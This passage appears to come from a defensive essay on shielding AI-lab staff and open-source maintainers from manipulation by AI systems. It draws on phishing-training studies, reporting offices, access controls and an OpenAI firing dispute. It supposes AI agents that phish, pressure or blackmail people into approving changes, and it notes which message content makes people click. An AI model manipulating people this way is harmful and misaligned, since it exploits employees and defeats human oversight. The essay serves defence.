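*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 19,500 employees of a large health-care organization. The organization randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups, then sent its staff ten kinds of simulated phishing email over eight months in 2023. Four groups saw different training pages when they clicked on a bad link, and the fifth saw only an error message.

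UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that trained employees clicked on 1.7 percentage points fewer of the phishing emails than untrained employees. The content of the email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a request to update a password, but 30.8% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. More than half of the employees clicked at least once during the study. An AI that could keep trying new messages would also benefit from varied content and repeated attempts, even against trained staff.

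One likely reason for the small effect is that few people read the training. More than three-quarters of sessions lasted less than a minute, and employees finished only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fall for a later email. They may have been more careful people already, but Ho and colleagues found no such improvement among employees who finished a page of plain text, which suggests that the interactive lesson helped. The yearly security course that all staff had to take made no detectable difference.

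The study covered one employer and counted clicks, not stolen passwords, but its main result held up elsewhere. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company and found that training had no significant effect on clicks or reporting. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found that rewards didn't help and that training could make employees overconfident.

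The trained employees in San Diego were about a tenth less likely to click, in relative terms. If training against AI manipulation worked equally well, it would lower the risk from the group of 100 from 9.5% to about 8.7%, while cutting the group to 20 would lower it to 2.0%. Live, individual instruction might do better, but Ho and colleagues point out that it would have to be affordable for a large workforce.

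They expect better value from technical measures, such as hardware login keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. These measures protect people who have already been fooled. They would not have helped the maintainer in the July 2026 incident, because the agent was trying to get the maintainer to approve a change from the maintainer's own account. For such cases, the closest equivalent is a rule that limits what one mistaken approval can do, such as holding every flagged DNA order until a second reviewer agrees.

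### Reporting and support

Staff who notice an approach can protect everyone else if they report it quickly. In 36% to 55% of the simulated campaigns that Rozema and Davis studied, somebody reported the email before anybody clicked. Training didn't significantly improve this. In Verizon's data, however, recently trained users reported phishing about four times as often, though this may partly reflect which people had received training. Whether or not training helps, an organization can make better use of the reports it already gets by acting on them within minutes.

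Someone who refused an AI's approach can easily report it, but someone who has already helped the AI must admit a mistake, and someone facing blackmail may have to reveal the secret. A confidential office that can offer legal help, counseling and paid leave gives both a reason to come forward. It could also suspend an employee's access during a crisis without treating this as a punishment. But the office can't keep everything confidential, because the security team must learn enough to stop the attack.

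A dispute at OpenAI shows how easily a company can discourage staff from reporting concerns. In September 2026, its security team asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones because it suspected them of leaking information about model designs. The company fired them a week later. OpenAI said they had broken rules on sensitive information and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. The researchers deny leaking anything, according to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns.

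Another of the three said they had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove their access to an executive's email. By this account, the company didn't remove it, and the researcher opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported it at once, and was later told that repeated access to the email was the reason for the firing. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself. Outsiders can't tell which version is right, but employees who believe the researcher may not report their own mistakes. Removing the access when the researcher asked would have avoided the problem.

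### What is feasible for each layer

| Layer | Narrowing access | Helping people resist | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could complete a step alone | A second approver whom the requester doesn't choose | Confirming unusual requests through a separate channel | Some have no colleague who could approve |
| Would need one or two others | Restricted interfaces and short-lived permissions; isolated rooms for the most capable models | Individual briefings and support | Slower research |
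| Could only contribute | Removing access the job doesn't require | Hardware login keys and an easy way to report | Large numbers, spread over many employers |

Where one person can complete a step alone, the most useful change is to require a second person. A help desk can do this fairly easily by requiring a second worker's approval and a call back before anyone resets an administrator's login. This is harder to arrange for a program maintained by a single volunteer. Companies that depend on the program could pay for a second maintainer, but they would have to make sure that the newcomer was not an attacker like "Jia Tan", who became a maintainer of XZ Utils and added a backdoor.

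Individual support is realistic for the estimated 250 to 500 people with access to weights at Anthropic and OpenAI. At one adviser per 50 people, the companies would need 5 to 10 advisers, costing $1 million to $5 million a year at the salaries above. Including the disputed cloud staff would raise this to 43 to 69 advisers. Hardware that hides the weights from cloud staff would probably be a better solution, and would move most of them into the layer of people who could only contribute. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this technology was the right next step, although it was not ready for general use in 2024.

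The thousands of people who could only contribute can't all have an adviser, and there is little reason to give them one. A company can provide login keys and quick reporting without knowing which of them an AI will approach. Contractors and volunteers will often be left out unless the companies that rely on them pay for these protections.

### Objections to protecting people

Protection can turn into surveillance. The federal guidance behind the SL5 draft recommends checking personnel records for warning signs, because grievances and conflicts with colleagues precede some insider crimes. It also acknowledges serious privacy concerns and recommends involving lawyers. Monitoring may itself cause resentment, and many unhappy employees will never harm anyone. A company can reduce the problem by recording what people do on its most sensitive systems and leaving their private lives alone. Narrowing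 access also helps, since fewer people would need close monitoring.

A published list of the people in critical roles could certainly help attackers choose whom to approach. Publishing only the types of roles and their approximate numbers is less risky, because job advertisements and professional profiles already reveal much of this. It also lets outsiders point out a missing role, such as the July maintainer's, which they can do only if they know which roles a company has considered.

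Attackers may also move on to someone with less protection. RAND warns that extra spending against one kind of attack doesn't make up for gaps in the defenses against another. Making the three administrators in the example of 48 people completely reliable would still remove most of the risk. But after adding each protection, the company should check who has become the easiest target, including people who work for other organizations.

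Protecting decision-makers could also cut them off from honest criticism. An executive who has learned to suspect persuasion may dismiss a sincere warning as manipulation, especially if it is unwelcome. An aide or AI system that screened the executive's messages for manipulative arguments would decide which criticism got through, and would have the kind of leverage that Philby had over British officials. Verifying senders' identities would stop impostors without anyone having to judge their arguments.

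Outside critics need access too. Mint reports that Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, "employee-like access" to its systems, except for some information such as model designs. OpenAI ran a similar trial but, according to METR, redacted some of the findings that METR could share. Both companies have real secrets to protect, but every restriction on what outsiders may see or publish makes executives more dependent on their own staff and AI systems to tell them when they are wrong.
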